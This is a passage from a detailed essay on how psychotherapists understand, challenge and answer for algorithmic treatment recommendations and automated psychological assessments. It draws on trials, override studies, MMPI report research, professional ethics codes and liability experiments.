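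Clinicians may also have been unsure what data the algorithm uses. One valued it because it used personality traits, and Lees describes it that way too. But her own review lists seven inputs for the published model, none of which is personality: age, minority ethnic group, unemployment, disability, depression score, impairment in daily life and neighbourhood deprivation. The version in the trial may differ, since patients in the trial also complete a personality questionnaire. A clinician in the control group thought the algorithm used medication and where patients live. The published model does use the neighbourhood, but its developers tried antidepressant medication as an input and dropped it.

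These details matter because clinicians need to know the inputs to recognise a "broken leg" case, where a fact outside the model makes its advice wrong. One of the clinicians gave the good example of patients who had previously disliked CBT, and another added patients who would struggle with its homework.

The clinicians interviewed rarely disagreed with the software, so the interviews provide little evidence about what clinicians do when they disagree with it. One clinician agreed with it nine times out of ten, and another thought she had agreed every time. Three of the four patients said the recommendation matched what they already wanted. One of them said that if it hadn't, she would have liked the software to explain why.

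The patients who received recommendations felt more hopeful about therapy afterward, while most of those in the control group reported no change. Hope may improve the outcome, because patients who expect therapy to help tend to do better. A recommendation could therefore help a patient even if the software had picked the therapy at random. Patients in the trial report how confident they are that the treatment will work, but no group receives random recommendations, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of hope from that of good matching.

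The people Lees interviewed probably liked the software more than most. Of the 354 patients in the trial at that point, only 11 returned consent forms. Lees invited only clinicians who had used the software with at least one patient, so those who had avoided it had no chance to explain why. She noted in her research log that she enjoyed hearing praise for the software and found it a little frustrating when clinicians didn't see its benefits. She tried to guard against this bias by keeping to her prepared questions, and a second researcher coded the interviews independently.

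### Treatments that include medication

Two studies from psychiatry tested similar tools for choices that involve medication. In *Adolescent, parent, and provider attitudes toward a machine learning based clinical decision support system*, Gunlicks-Stoessel, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried a tool that predicts how a depressed teenager would fare with CBT, the antidepressant fluoxetine or both. It displays the recommended treatment alongside the questionnaire scores. The clinicians, American therapists with master's degrees, watched a 20-minute video and attended an hour of live training, which covered how the researchers had developed the tool, how to carry out its interviews and how to discuss its advice. They also received sample scripts for answering common questions.

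The therapists used the tool with six families. It rated all three options about equally good for four of them, and recommended the combination for one and medication alone for the other. All six families chose the combination, so the choices would have been the same if the tool had always suggested it. The family advised to use medication alone chose the combination because the teenager wanted a therapist to talk to, and the parent and therapist wanted as much help as possible. They could give these reasons without knowing anything about the tool's calculation.

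Before this test, the researchers had shown the tool to groups of teenagers, parents and therapists. All three groups wanted to know how the questionnaire answers had led to the recommendation. One teenager complained that the tool "doesn't tell me how they came to the conclusion". Families struggled to grasp that a single equation combined all the scores, and they expected the therapist to explain it. Therapists may therefore need to understand more than the decision itself requires, so that they can answer patients' questions. The therapists said they would need protected time to learn the tool, and that their clinics' productivity targets left little room for this. The study was too small to show whether the tool improved treatment, and it did not measure whether the teenagers got better.

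PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool that personalises the choice of antidepressant, was tested in a much larger trial, with 540 patients in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom. Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues report the results in *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026). After eight weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 27% in usual care. After 24 weeks, the average PHQ-9 score was 7.1 in the PETRUSHKA group and 9.2 in usual care.

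The 24-week scores come from only 129 patients in each group, fewer than half of those who started. If patients who were still depressed were harder to reach in one group than in the other, the difference in scores could be misleading. The trial was also not double-blind. Patients who hear that a tool has picked a drug to suit them may put up with side effects for longer, so fewer would stop taking it even if it were no better for them. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge that the missing data and the lack of blinding limit their results.

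### What the trials say about understanding

None of these trials compared clinicians who understood an algorithm well with clinicians who understood it poorly. In the StratCare trial, one group received the software and the extra hour of training, and the other received neither. The hour may have been essential, or a one-page leaflet might have worked just as well. The training on talking with patients may also have mattered more than the training on the algorithm.

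The StratCare trial shows that clinicians can use an algorithm in routine care without first taking a course in statistics, and that their patients can do better on average. This supports the view that a clinician may rely on a well-tested tool without being able to follow its calculations. But average outcomes can improve even if clinicians miss every mistake the algorithm makes, as long as its advice is good often enough. The 47.7% of patients who did not reach remission include those who received bad advice and many for whom no treatment would have worked, and nobody can tell the two groups apart.

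Researchers could test the value of understanding directly by giving every service the same software and randomly assigning some to longer training. But better understanding helps a patient only when it improves a decision, which may not happen often, so the benefit may be hard to detect. The whole StratCare package raised remission by about 7 percentage points. If better training added another 2 points, from 50% to 52%, a trial would need nearly 10,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even before allowing for differences between clinicians.

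A smaller study could measure clinicians' decisions instead of patients' remission. After the training, both groups could work through the same invented cases with planted errors. It could include a few dozen clinicians who already use the software every day. None of the experiments with written cases has tested such clinicians on a choice between psychological therapies.

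## How can a clinician challenge a recommendation?

A therapist who disagrees with an algorithm may have found an error in the patient's data, may doubt that the model suits this patient, or may think the model is wrong for everyone. She needs different evidence for each objection, and she can't act on all of them herself.

Contestability is the practical ability to question a recommendation, have it examined and change the outcome. An explanation alone doesn't provide this. A therapist may see from a chart that unemployment decided the recommendation, and know that the patient has a job. But if only the booking office can edit the intake form, she can do little about the error. Mulligan argues in *Shaping Our Tools* that contestability has distinct advantages over transparency and explainability. She also thinks that designing for it would keep health professionals more engaged with decision-support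 software than current laws and professional standards do.

### Three kinds of challenge

| What may be wrong | What the clinician needs to know | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's data | Which entries the model used and what they mean | The clinician and the patient, at once |
| The fit between the patient and the model | Which patients were in the records, and which facts the model lacks | The clinician, for this patient; the service or developer, for similar patients |
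| The model | How its forecasts compared with outcomes across many patients | The service and the developer |

The invented patient has no job according to her intake form, so the model recommends counselling. Three weeks later, she tells the therapist that she started work on Monday. The therapist corrects the entry and runs the model again, and it now recommends CBT by a margin of 1.0 point.

For this, the therapist had to know that employment was an input and be able to change it, but she didn't need the formulas. She should also repeat the PHQ-9, because that score is as old as the employment entry. If it has fallen from 16 to 13, the predictions become 8.2 after CBT and 9.2 after counselling. CBT still leads by 1.0 point, but its forecast no longer counts as remission because it is less than 6 points below the new starting score.

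The model also gives a job she has had for four days the same weight as one she has had for ten years. If few patients in the training records started work just before therapy, that weight may not apply to her. To judge this, the therapist needs a description of the patients in the records, including their ages, languages and diagnoses, and of whom the researchers excluded. A similar doubt arises when an otherwise ordinary patient has a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the model has no input for. In both cases the therapist can set the recommendation aside but can't stop the software from giving the same advice for the next similar patient.

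A therapist can't show that the model is wrong from one disappointing result. If the model forecast a 60% chance of remission for each of 20 patients, she would expect 12 to reach it, but even with a perfectly calibrated model, nine or fewer would do so about one time in eight. If only 90 of 200 such patients across the service went into remission, a result that poor would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The therapist can report her suspicion, but someone has to collect the forecasts and outcomes, and the service has to decide whether to stop using the model.

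### Disputing an automated rating

Psychotherapists have already had to respond to software that rates their work. CORE-MI analyses recordings of motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which the therapist helps clients find their own reasons to change. According to the *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference* of an American research society, its developers used 1,825 sessions to build and test it, and trained the algorithms on 356 that people had coded in detail.

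Hirsch and colleagues, who worked on the system's design, argued for contestability in a 2017 paper. They reasoned that models will always make some mistakes, so the people responsible for the results must be able to step in before anyone acts on a prediction. They proposed letting users trace a summary score back to the separate judgements behind it and record their disagreement.

CORE-MI classifies what the therapist says. Open questions and reflections (restating the client's meaning) fit the method, while unsolicited advice and confrontation don't. The program calculates the ratio of the two kinds of behaviour and also scores empathy, supportiveness and overall fidelity to the method.

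Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018), in *It's hard to argue with a computer*, had 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors conduct a mock session, then interviewed them about the ratings they received. The novices seemed willing to accept the ratings because they considered them objective. The experienced counsellors were more likely to question ratings that didn't match their own view of how they had done. Neither reaction shows whether the ratings were accurate. An experienced counsellor who rejects a low empathy score may have caught an error, or may overestimate her own empathy.

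CORE-MI's summary displays the session recording, coloured by speaker, and counts how often each behaviour occurred. A counsellor who doubts the number of open questions can check it against the recording. An empathy score is much harder to dispute because no single passage settles it. *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* describes an evaluation in which more than 80% of the 21 providers reported that CORE-MI was easy to use and that they intended to adopt it. Some participants had trouble interpreting the measures, however, and the ease-of-use ratings don't show whether providers could challenge a score.

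All the counsellors whom Hirsch and colleagues interviewed thought the tool could support feedback and supervision, but four worried that workplaces could misuse it. A trainee can comfortably tell a supervisor that a score looks wrong, but a counsellor whose manager uses the score to decide on promotions takes a greater risk by objecting, even if both see the same screen. These questions now extend beyond motivational interviewing. Malins, Figueredo and colleagues (2026), in *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, tested a ten-week programme that gives therapists treating anxiety and depression automated feedback on their sessions.

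### Accepting part of a recommendation

Clinicians can also accept one part of a recommendation and reject another. The best evidence of this comes from intensive care. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 clinicians to think aloud while they chose treatments for four patients from real hospital records. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and often disagree about how much of each to give.

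The clinicians treated one patient without advice. For the next three, they saw recommendations from a model trained to reduce deaths, first as plain text, then with a SHAP chart, and finally with a ranking of five treatments. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what doctors had most often done.

Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Twelve adapted it, for example by accepting the fluids but not the drug, changing the dose, or giving one treatment first and waiting to see how the patient responded. Three either followed a recommendation completely or dismissed it, and followed it mainly when they were unsure. The remaining two accepted at least part of every recommendation. Seniority didn't seem to explain the differences.

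Adding the SHAP chart raised ratings of the advice's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. But clinicians chose the full recommended treatment about 42% of the time, however the researchers presented the advice. Without advice, they had chosen the same treatment 33% of the time, only about two fewer decisions out of 24.

Many of the clinicians' objections concerned missing information. Eleven said they would want to examine the patient at the bedside, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. In psychotherapy, an assessor who disagrees with a recommendation can likewise ask another question before deciding.

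Clinicians also objected to the model's design. The model divided fluid doses into five levels based on past records, and the third level was only 75 millilitres over four hours. One clinician compared this to "sprinkling water on her". Anyone used to ordering fluids could see that the dose was odd, but only the developers could change the levels.

The clinicians seldom asked whether the model suited a particular kind of patient. Even those who negotiated trusted it about the same amount whoever they were treating. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore suggest that developers test recommendations separately for specific types of patient and gradually introduce those that pass, instead of relying on clinicians to learn where the model fails.

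We don't know whether negotiating led to better treatment, because nobody knows the best treatment for these patients. A compromise may also be untested. If StratCare recommends high-intensity therapy, but the assessor and patient agree to try guided self-help for three weeks first, the evidence for going straight to high-intensity therapy doesn't cover their plan. A service that records only "accepted" or "rejected" couldn't learn how such compromises turn out.

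### The cost of overrides

The largest studies of overrides come from criminal justice, where officials use scoring tools to predict who will commit another crime. American federal probation officers score each person on 15 items to get one of four risk levels, which the officers can then override. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) analysed records of 259,571 people. Officers had overridden the level for 10.6% of them, nearly always to a higher one.

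The table shows how well the levels predicted arrest within two years among the people whose level the officers had changed. The measure is the AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Reason for the override | Original level | Adjusted level |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Policy on sex offences | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Officer's discretion | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Under the policy on sex offences, officers moved almost everyone to the highest level, so the adjusted levels barely distinguished between people. Discretionary overrides also made the predictions worse, but by less, even though officers had to justify each one and get a supervisor's approval. The most common justification was substance abuse, which officers gave in 25.1% of these cases. The tool already scores it, so some officers probably counted it twice.

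*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) found a similar pattern among 40,539 people in Ontario. Assessors had overridden 15.4% of the risk levels, raising them in 94.1% of those cases, and the adjusted levels generally predicted new offences less well. The direction of an override may matter, though, because upward and downward overrides produced different results in a sample of 3,646 people described in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018).

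These studies may overstate the harm. A justified override to a higher level will look like a mistake if the closer supervision prevents an arrest. Cohen and colleagues argue against this explanation because 15.0% of the people with overrides were arrested, whether they are sorted by their original or their adjusted levels. But both sortings count the same people and the same arrests, so the overall rate couldn't have differed. A psychotherapy service would have the same difficulty judging its assessors' overrides.

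Accuracy is also the wrong measure for some overrides. The invented patient can accept both forecasts and still prefer counselling. The policy on sex offences partly reflected concern for public safety. A probation service might supervise someone closely because a new offence would be especially serious, even if unlikely. An AUC that counts every kind of arrest equally can't show whether that is a good decision.

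But this defence applies only to overrides that don't predict an outcome. An officer who raises someone's level because "the score underestimates his risk" has made a prediction, as has a therapist who writes "she won't do well in CBT", and it is fair to judge both on accuracy. A therapist who writes "she doesn't want CBT" has given a reason for a different decision without disputing the forecast.

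### What patients get to see

Patients can question a recommendation only if they know about it. For *Decision support in the management of musculoskeletal disorders* (2026), Klevanger, Bones and colleagues interviewed 10 Norwegian physiotherapists and 11 patients who had used SupportPrim, a system for treating pain in muscles and joints. One screen shows a profile based on the patient's questionnaire answers. Another shows the three most similar past patients who did well and the treatments they received, along with further recommendations. The designers intended physiotherapists to look at both screens with their patients.

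The physiotherapists sometimes doubted that the patients were similar. One said the patients occasionally looked as if someone had entered them at random. For some people with chronic fatigue syndrome, the system suggested a level of activity that the physiotherapists considered unsafe. They attributed the poor matches to the small number of patients in the database.

Showing only successful patients also makes a recommendation harder to challenge. Suppose 30 similar patients received stretching and only three improved. The screen could show those three and make stretching look like an excellent choice. To dispute the recommendation, a physiotherapist would also need to see the 27 who didn't improve.

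The physiotherapists tended to show patients the treatment screen when it supported their plan. One liked having "backing for what I am saying". Another didn't want to open the screen when it recommended stretching and passive treatment, because the patient had just begun to accept a more active approach. That may have been good clinical judgement, but a patient who sees the software's recommendations only when they match the physiotherapist's plan will overestimate how often the two match, and won't be able to ask about the differences.

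Only two of the 11 patients had looked at the treatment screen with their physiotherapist, and six had seen neither screen. Most were happy to leave the choice of treatment to the physiotherapist, and they felt very much included in their consultations. Klevanger and colleagues point out that patients can feel involved without sharing in the decision. The profile screen was more successful, as patients mostly recognised themselves in it and it led some to talk about problems, such as poor sleep, that they might not otherwise have mentioned.

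*Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes between systems that let expert users challenge an algorithm and systems that let the people affected by a decision challenge it. A therapy patient can't audit a model, even if she has a legal right to an explanation. But she knows better than anyone whether she has a job, which therapies she has tried, and whether she cares more about her mood or getting back to work.

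### A workable procedure

A service could start by asking every patient to check the data entered about them before anyone runs the model. Otherwise, therapists may look for errors only when they dislike the result. For example, a therapist who prefers CBT might check the data only when the model recommends counselling. She would then correct errors that led to counselling but miss those that led to CBT.

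When the therapist and patient depart from the recommendation, the therapist should write down a specific reason and state whether the model already uses that information. For the invented patient, the note could be:

> After we corrected the employment entry, the model predicted a result 1.0 point better with CBT than with counselling. We chose counselling because the client wants to talk about her mother's death and doesn't want homework. The model's inputs don't include this reason. We are following her preference and don't expect the outcome to differ from the forecast.

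The probation officers' overrides show that a supervisor's approval isn't enough. A supervisor could also check that the therapist's reason for an override doesn't rely on information the algorithm already counted. They could review some of the recommendations that therapists accepted too, because a therapist who never notices errors will have no overrides to discuss.

The Government of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* cites a rule of thumb from criminal justice that 5% to 15% of final decisions should differ from the score, split evenly between upward and downward changes. The StratCare trial's departure rate of 10.3% falls within that range. Nobody has shown that the range suits psychotherapy, and therapists could stay within it while overriding the wrong cases. But if nearly all of a service's overrides send people to longer treatments,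 a supervisor has good reason to read the notes.

The service should also pass the reasons for overrides on to the developers. If employment entries are often wrong, the developers can reword the question on the form. If therapists repeatedly override recommendations for patients who use an interpreter, the developers can check how many such patients were in the training records and add a warning. They shouldn't simply retrain the model to agree with the overrides. One of the intensive care clinicians suggested judging the software by how closely it matched the clinician's own decisions, but a model built that way would also reproduce the clinician's mistakes.

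Therapists can test their own judgement by writing down a revised forecast, such as a 40% chance of remission with CBT where the model predicted 60%. If the patient has CBT anyway, the service can later compare both forecasts with the outcome. Over several hundred patients, this would show whether therapists' adjustments make the forecasts more accurate, without anyone having to guess how patients would have done in another therapy.

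The therapist should tell the patient about any disagreement with the software while she can still influence the decision. The therapist could explain that the software slightly favours CBT, that the predicted difference is one point on a 27-point scale, and that counselling seems a reasonable choice given what she wants to work on. They can also agree on a date to review her progress and on what would make them switch treatments.

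## Who answers for an automated psychological assessment?

A therapist can check the data, discuss the recommendation with her patient and record her reasons, and still act on bad advice. Someone then has to explain the mistake and correct it. Psychologists have argued about who that should be since the 1960s, when computers began to write reports on personality tests. These reports were an early form of automated psychological assessment, in which software scores, interprets or classifies a person's psychological state or traits.

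### How a computer writes up a personality test

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a questionnaire with several hundred true-or-false statements. Software adds up the answers that belong to each scale, such as depression or hysteria, and converts the total to a score. The average score is 50, and 70 is unusually high. A second program turns the scores into sentences.

Moreland (1991), in *Assessment of Validity in Computer-Based Test Interpretations*, traces the first test-interpretation program to the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. It chose from 62 statements, most of them linked to a high score on a single scale. Later programs combined several scales and produced reports that read like a letter from an expert colleague. One mail-in service ran for 17 years and was used by about a quarter of the eligible psychiatrists and psychologists in the United States.

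One program prints that a person "may keep problems to himself too much" if his scores meet several conditions. Two scales that pick up guarded answers must both be higher than a third scale that picks up unusual answers, and the third must be below 55. Four clinical scales must be below 65. He must also meet at least one of five further conditions, such as a hysteria score above 69. If the hysteria condition is the only one of the five he meets, the program prints the statement when he scores 70 but not when he scores 69. His score could easily change by a point if he took the test again next week.

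Some developers derive their rules from data. Lachar and Gdowski did this for a questionnaire about children's behaviour, using records of 431 children and teenagers. Clinicians judged that 39% of them disliked school, including 28% to 30% of those who scored below 90 on the delinquency scale and 70% of the highest scorers. The researchers' rule describes everyone who scores above 89 as disliking school. In that group 57% did, so the description is wrong for the other 43%, and a reader who sees only the description can't tell how often it is wrong.

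Moreland knew of only two programs on the market with rules derived from data in this way. For the others, an expert wrote the rules and relied on clinical experience where research was lacking.

### Why the reports seemed so accurate

In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality profile but led them to think each profile was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. People accept a vague description as a good account of themselves even though it would fit almost anyone. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

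Clinicians can make the same mistake about their patients. Many early studies simply asked clinicians whether a computer's report fitted the patient. The psychologist James Butcher compared this to a policeman showing a witness a single photograph instead of a line-up.

Moreland and Onstad had seven psychologists and a psychiatrist rate 86 pairs of reports. One report in each pair came from the patient's own MMPI and the other from a similar but different set of scores. The raters thought one report was "experimental" but didn't know which. The table shows how often they judged each section accurate.

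| Section of the report | Patient's own scores | Someone else's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of the answers | 90% | 79% |
| Symptoms | 74% | 43% |
| Relationships | 80% | 61% |
| Stability of behaviour | 90% | 75% |
| Diagnosis | 82% | 48% |
| Treatment | 76% | 53% |

Across all sections, the raters accepted 82% of the genuine ones and 60% of the mismatched ones. The reports therefore contained real information about the patients, especially about symptoms and diagnosis. But if a clinic had mixed up two patients' answer sheets, these clinicians would have accepted most of the wrong report. The 60% probably overstates how gullible they were, because the researchers chose similar scores and some of the mismatched statements may have been true.

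Good prose can also mislead clinicians. In 1974, Chase asked clinicians to rate reports from three companies, then compared the reports with separate ratings of the same patients. The clinicians thought one company's reports were poor, and the raters complained about their clumsy English, but those reports matched the separate ratings better than the other two companies' reports did. Chase used only three MMPI profiles, so her result may not hold more widely, but it is a warning to any therapist who finds a chatbot's description of a patient convincing.

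Computer reports agreed only modestly with outside evidence. In an earlier study by Moreland, clinicians rated 70 people based on computer reports. Their ratings correlated at only 0.36 on average with ratings made when the people took the test. Hedlund and colleagues checked a program's statements against the hospital records of 100 psychiatric inpatients and found a false-positive rate of 62%. Some of the statements counted as false may have been right, since records often leave out symptoms.

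Moreland, who worked for a company that provided assessment services, concluded that the practical problems with studies of this kind were too great to overcome. He thought asking clinicians about accuracy would be more productive. Asking them is reasonable only if researchers include mismatched reports, as he did.

### The unsigned report

Matarazzo (1986), in *Computerized Clinical Psychological Test Interpretations*, accepted that computer reports might one day describe a person well enough to stand alone. Until research showed that they could, he wanted only clinicians trained in their use to have them, and only as tools. In his subtitle, he complains that the reports are "all mean and no sigma". Sigma is the symbol for standard deviation, which measures how much people differ. A report has this fault if it describes the average person with certain scores without mentioning how much such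 people vary, as with the rule about disliking school.

He also objected that nobody signed the reports. A psychologist who signs a report has to defend it to patients, colleagues and lawyers, and her licence may depend on it. An unsigned printout could influence a diagnosis or a court case without anyone having to defend it.

Several psychologists replied, including Fowler and Butcher in "All Sigma and No Meaning". Moreland presents the case for the reports. They let an ordinary clinician consult someone who has spent years studying the test, and a computer applies its rules more consistently than people, who get tired. Clinicians' own interpretations of tests also have low validity, so it would be unfair to reject the reports for falling short of a standard that clinicians don't meet either.

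The last point is good, but it doesn't answer the objection about signatures, because a tired psychologist who misreads a test has still signed her report. The study of mismatched reports raises a different problem for Matarazzo. His remedy was a qualified reader, but the people who accepted 60% of the mismatched sections were qualified. A clinician's signature makes her answerable for the report but doesn't mean she would have noticed an error in it.

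### What professional rules ask

The American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code holds psychologists responsible for the automated reports they use. Under standard 9.09, they remain responsible for applying and interpreting tests "whether they score and interpret such tests themselves or use automated or other services". They must also choose scoring services based on evidence that the program is valid. Standard 2.01 limits them to work within their competence. In new areas without recognised training, they must still take reasonable steps to ensure that they work competently.

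The American Psychological Association (APA) has been revising this code. Its December 2024 draft, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct*, keeps the rule on automated scoring almost unchanged and adds a section on technology. Public comments closed in March 2025. The task force was still presenting a "current draft" on 6 August 2026, according to the APA convention programme *Ethics Committee Presents*. So the existing code still applied then, and the new wording may have changed since 2024.

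Under the 2024 draft, psychologists who use AI would have to make "reasonable efforts" to review evidence that it is valid for the intended use and to identify its limitations. "Reasonable" means what psychologists doing similar work would judge right, given what the psychologist knew or should have known. But they would be responsible for the content of AI-assisted findings and recommendations without any such qualification. A psychologist who carefully read the manual and the validation studies would have made reasonable efforts, but she would still be responsible if a hidden fault in the software produced a false finding.

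Psychologists would also have to stop technology from overriding their professional judgement. Following a well-tested formula should count as professional judgement, as long as the psychologist has considered whether it suits the patient and could explain why she followed it. Statistical formulas have on average been slightly more accurate than clinicians, so patients would often do worse if psychologists always preferred their first impression.

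In June 2025, the American Psychological Association (APA) also published advice for psychologists who work in health care, *Ethical guidance for AI in the professional practice of health service psychology* (2025). Talbot (2025), in *APA Ethical Guidance for AI in Professional Practice*, lists its main requirements as openness with clients, protection against bias, data privacy, validation of tools and human oversight. AI should support the psychologist's judgement without replacing it.

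The American Psychological Association's *Evaluation of an AI-Enabled Clinical or Administrative Tool* (2024) is a checklist that includes questions about cost, encryption, the sale of data and whether the company has clinicians among its leaders. For the question on evidence of safety and effectiveness, the possible answers include FDA clearance, a randomised trial and a study in routine care. A psychologist can also tick a box for a company that has not studied its own tool but cites research on the underlying treatment, such as CBT.

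That box could mislead someone choosing a treatment-recommendation algorithm, because trials showing that CBT works don't test whether software can pick the patients who should have it. The checklist also has no question about how often the tool is wrong or whose records the developers used. The APA describes it as a starting point, and a psychologist who relied on it alone would learn more about where the company keeps the data than about whether to believe the output.

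The Australian Psychological Society's *Using AI in psychological practice* introduces more specific guidelines for the society's members. Psychologists should understand a tool's intended use and limitations, how it works, how the company updates it, and where bias or "drift" (a gradual loss of accuracy) might occur. They should also check its output and judge the evidence behind it. Clients must give written consent to each tool separately, because software that takes notes carries different risks from software that influences treatment.

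The society is a membership body, and the regulator is the Psychology Board of Australia. The board has applied its own code of conduct to all the country's psychologists since 1 December 2025, according to *Global Developments in Ethics Relevant to Psychology*, a page from the International Association of Applied Psychology. Britain's regulator is the Health and Care Professions Council. Its standards for practitioner psychologists, in force since September 2023, require them to be able to use digital technologies appropriate to their practice, but this requirement does not specify how much they must know about any particular tool.

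### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have held that people are responsible for a bad result only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle lacks knowledge. Ignorance doesn't excuse someone who could easily have found out, so a nurse who gives the wrong drug because she didn't read a correct label is still to blame.

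The model recommends counselling for the invented patient who has just started a job only because her intake form is out of date. A therapist who knows about the job and can edit the form, but doesn't, meets both the knowledge and control conditions. If only the booking office can edit the form and the therapist's manager requires her to follow the recommendation, the therapist has the knowledge but little control. If she can choose any treatment but nobody has told her that the model uses employment as an input, she has control but doesn't know that the job matters. We would then need to ask whether she could have found out.

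Therapists seem to care most about control. For *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* (2026), Kuang, Pope and Zhang interviewed 18 American psychotherapists about generative AI. The therapists trusted it when they could supervise it and when little depended on the result, as with notes and brainstorming. They trusted it less for tasks that called for serious clinical judgement. They thought that interpreting a case should remain up to them, and that the power to stop the software was not enough. But a therapist with full authority to interpret a case may still know too little about a tool to interpret its output correctly.

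In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel made the operators think a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Early accounts blamed the operators, although they had acted on a badly designed display.

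The Australian Psychological Society holds psychologists "solely responsible for all outcomes" when they use AI. Psychologists are expected to know how a tool changes over time, but only the company can tell them, and it might change the scoring without telling anyone. If psychologists take sole responsibility anyway, the company has less reason to be careful.

Still, there is a good argument for holding one person responsible. If the developer, publisher, employer and clinician share responsibility, each can point to the other three, and the patient gets no answer from anyone. The clinician is the one the patient has met, and she can usually refuse to use a tool she doesn't understand. If she has to answer for its assessments, she has a reason to ask questions before using it.

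This argument wrongly combines two jobs. Patients need somebody to listen to their complaint, explain what happened and get the mistake corrected, and the clinician is well placed to do that. It doesn't follow that she should take all the blame or pay all the compensation. A family doctor whose patient reacts to a contaminated drug has to treat the reaction and report it, but nobody would blame her for the contamination.

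The software cannot take over either job. In its 2026 report, a work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy notes that a model has "nothing at stake in what happens next", no matter how much information it receives about a patient.

### Dividing the work

If responsibility depends on control and knowledge, each party should answer for what it can change and what it knows or could find out.

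| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The rules or training records, and the tests of the finished model | Faults in the model, and false or missing information about its accuracy |
| Test publisher | Sales, the manual and software updates | Hiding known faults, selling to unqualified users, and changing the scoring without warning |
| Employing service | The choice of tool, staff training and time, and checks on results | Buying an untested tool, forcing staff to follow it, and failing to compare forecasts with outcomes |
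| Clinician | The data she enters, the decision for this patient, and what she tells the patient | Ignoring facts she knew or should have known, and using the tool for a purpose it doesn't suit |

Suppose an update to a scoring program adds 3 points to everyone's PHQ-9 score. A patient who should have scored 11 now scores 14, and no clinician would find a 14 suspicious. The publisher could have caught the error by running the update on a few completed questionnaires with known scores. The service could have noticed that its patients' average score had risen 3 points over a weekend. But if a patient who should have scored 26 came out at 29, the clinician should have noticed that the score was above the PHQ-9's maximum of 27.

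Responsibility for the same fault can therefore shift from one patient to the next, and it also depends on how the clinician works. An assessor in a large NHS service doesn't choose the software, but a therapist in private practice chooses it, pays for it and decides when to use it, so she has the service's duties as well as her own. A therapist who consults a general-purpose chatbot without her employer's knowledge also has both sets of duties. The chatbot has no scoring rules for her to check by running completed questionnaires through it, so she should expect to defend its advice entirely on grounds she has checked herself.

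Ethics codes can enforce only part of this division. Under the 2024 draft, psychologists who sell scoring services would have to describe their purpose, norms, validity and reliability accurately. But the American Psychological Association can discipline only its members, and a licensing board that adopts the code can apply it only to the people it licenses. Neither has authority over a software company that employs no psychologists, so the service has to rely on its contract with the company or on the law.

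A service could use the contract to get the knowledge its clinicians need, by requiring the publisher to announce every change to the scoring, disclose known faults within a set time and supply test cases with correct results. If the publisher refuses, the service will know before buying that it can't check an important part of the tool, and a manager who buys it anyway should answer for that choice.

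### What jurors might decide

Professional discipline and legal liability are separate. According to the APA's draft, breaking the code doesn't in itself make a psychologist liable in court. In a typical American malpractice case, the patient must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. Much of the thinking about AI in malpractice cases concerns doctors.

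In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen reasoned that doctors would be safest from liability if they used AI only to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. A doctor who follows unusual advice and harms a patient has departed from standard care, and having relied on the AI may be a poor defence. Limiting AI to confirmation would be a bad incentive, since advice can improve a decision only when it differs from what the doctor would have done.

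In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how jurors might judge a doctor who receives AI advice. They gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system advised a doctor and the patient came to harm. The advice was either standard or unusual, and the doctor either accepted or rejected it. When the advice was standard, participants judged doctors who accepted it more favourably than those who rejected it. When the advice was unusual, participants did not judge doctors more favourably for rejecting it and giving standard care. Following the software may therefore be less risky for doctors than the legal scholars feared.

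Disagreeing with software looks riskier in a newer experiment. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty, compared with about 73% when the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. Telling people how often the software was wrong tended to reduce the blame.

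The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and only the software's output differed. A psychologist who rejects a correct warning might face a similar reaction, even if the same software had given a hundred false warnings that month. She would have a better defence if she could state the software's error rate and show the reason she recorded at the time for rejecting the warning.

These experiments don't show how a real case would end, because the participants read short case descriptions and didn't hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. Lawsuits over therapy are also harder to win than lawsuits over radiology. A scan can show that the bleed was there, but a patient who didn't improve with CBT would struggle to prove that counselling would have worked. She would have a stronger case if the software had missed an obvious suicide risk, or if a false finding had cost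 her a job or custody of her children.

### Secret scoring in court

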